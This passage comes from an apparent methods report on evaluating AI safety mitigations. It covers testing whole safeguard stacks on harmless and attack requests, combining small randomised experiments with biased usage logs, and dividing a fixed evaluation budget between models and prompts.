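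The study's tests of the complete stack are more useful to a developer. From separate tests of each safeguard, the researchers estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of the harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Their estimates of attack success were also too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. Developers should therefore test the complete stack they plan to release, on harmless requests as well as attacks.

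### Joining a small experiment to a large record

Randomised experiments are usually small, while the logs of a popular product may cover millions of conversations. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to combine the two when users choose which language model they use. A user who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and rate its summaries highly, so the ratings in the log don't show how other users would rate that model.

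Their method relies on the fact that anyone with access to a model can rerun it on stored prompts.

1. Rerun each model on the stored prompts to see which responses it gives.
2. In a small experiment, choose the model at random for each user and record the outcome.
3. From the experiment, estimate r(x, m), the average outcome when prompt x gets response m.
4. For each model, average r over its rerun responses.

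Random assignment makes the users who see a given response to a prompt typical of all the users who send that prompt. Users in the log may not be typical, because they chose the model that produced the response. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to identify the answer without the log, which they use only to reduce error.

The same method could compare one model with and without a mitigation. Suppose responses to a type of risky question are either detailed or vague, and the experiment finds that users go on to do something harmful after 6% of detailed responses and 1% of vague ones. If reruns produce detailed responses 50% of the time without the mitigation and 10% with it, the expected rates of harm are 3.5% and 1.5%, so the mitigation prevents 2 harmful outcomes per 100 questions.

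This experiment is often unnecessary for measuring an ordinary harm rate, because a judge can decide whether a response is harmful by reading it. An evaluator can rerun the prompts with and without the mitigation and judge the results. The experiment is more useful when the outcome depends on what the user does, such as acting on an answer or leaving after an unnecessary refusal.

The proof covers only single exchanges in which the response depends only on the prompt and the model, so it fails for long conversations in which a user keeps adjusting the request. It also assumes that the choice of model affects the outcome only through the response, which rules out mitigations such as suspending accounts. The result covers only models that were part of the experiment. The reasoning should extend to a new model if its responses resemble ones already scored, but a model with new abilities may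 give responses unlike any in the experiment.

How much the log helps depends on its bias. Suppose an experiment estimates an effect with a standard error of 5 points, and the log gives an estimate with a standard error of 1 point and an unknown bias. If the bias is 2 points, the best weighted average of the two has a typical error of 2.0 points. If the bias is 9 points, as in the invented example, the typical error is 4.4 points, hardly better than the experiment's 5. The analyst has to estimate the bias from the gap between the two results, which is uncertain by about 5 points. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the experiment and the log and found that none was best in every setting. The amount of randomised data was one of the main factors in which methods did well.

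### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between models and prompts. Let s be the standard deviation of the paired result from one prompt to the next, τ the between-model spread, C the cost of adding a model to the study, and c the cost of running one prompt both ways. With k models and m prompts on each, the average effect has a variance of (τ² + s²/m)/k, and the cost is k(C + cm). The variance for a given cost is lowest when

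m = (s/τ) √(C/c).

In the paired example from Vicuna-7B, s is 43 points. If τ is 8 points and adding a model costs as much as 100 prompts, the best number of prompts per model is about 54. The table compares two plans that each cost about as much as 3,000 prompts. The last column uses the method of Higgins and colleagues, with the estimated spread also set to 8 points.

| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error of the average effect | 95% prediction interval for the next model |
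|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 3.7 points | ±28 points |
| 19 | 54 | 2.3 points | ±18 points |

Testing more models on fewer prompts each gives a much better forecast. The models should come from several families, include the target's closest predecessors, and differ in the one or two traits most likely to change the effect. The evaluator should also save part of the budget for the target model, since testing it on 50 prompts can be as informative as results from five other models.

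The evaluator should spend the budget first on mitigations whose results could change a decision. Filters and safety prompts are easy to turn on and off, so the evaluator can test them on every model in the study, and in all combinations if there are only two or three. Retesting the most important mitigations on the target model, with its full set of mitigations in place, is better than any forecast.

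Refusal training and data filtering need most of the training budget. A developer with enough compute for eight small training runs should usually train matched pairs, with and without the mitigation, instead of eight unrelated models. Three pairs of different sizes would show whether the effect changes with scale, and repeating one of them with a new random seed would give at least a rough idea of how much of that change is due to chance, which neither the protein study nor OpenAI's controlled comparison could estimate. For refusal training, both models in a pair can start from the same pretrained model, which saves most of the compute.

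A company can randomly assign live users to two versions of a classifier if it considers both safe enough to release. But it shouldn't switch off protection against severe misuse for a random half of the public, so it should run that comparison in internal tests.

Evaluators can cut some of these costs while the tests are running. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Evaluators who set their own stopping rule should base it on the width of the uncertainty interval, because stopping as soon as a mitigation appears to work tends to exaggerate its effect.
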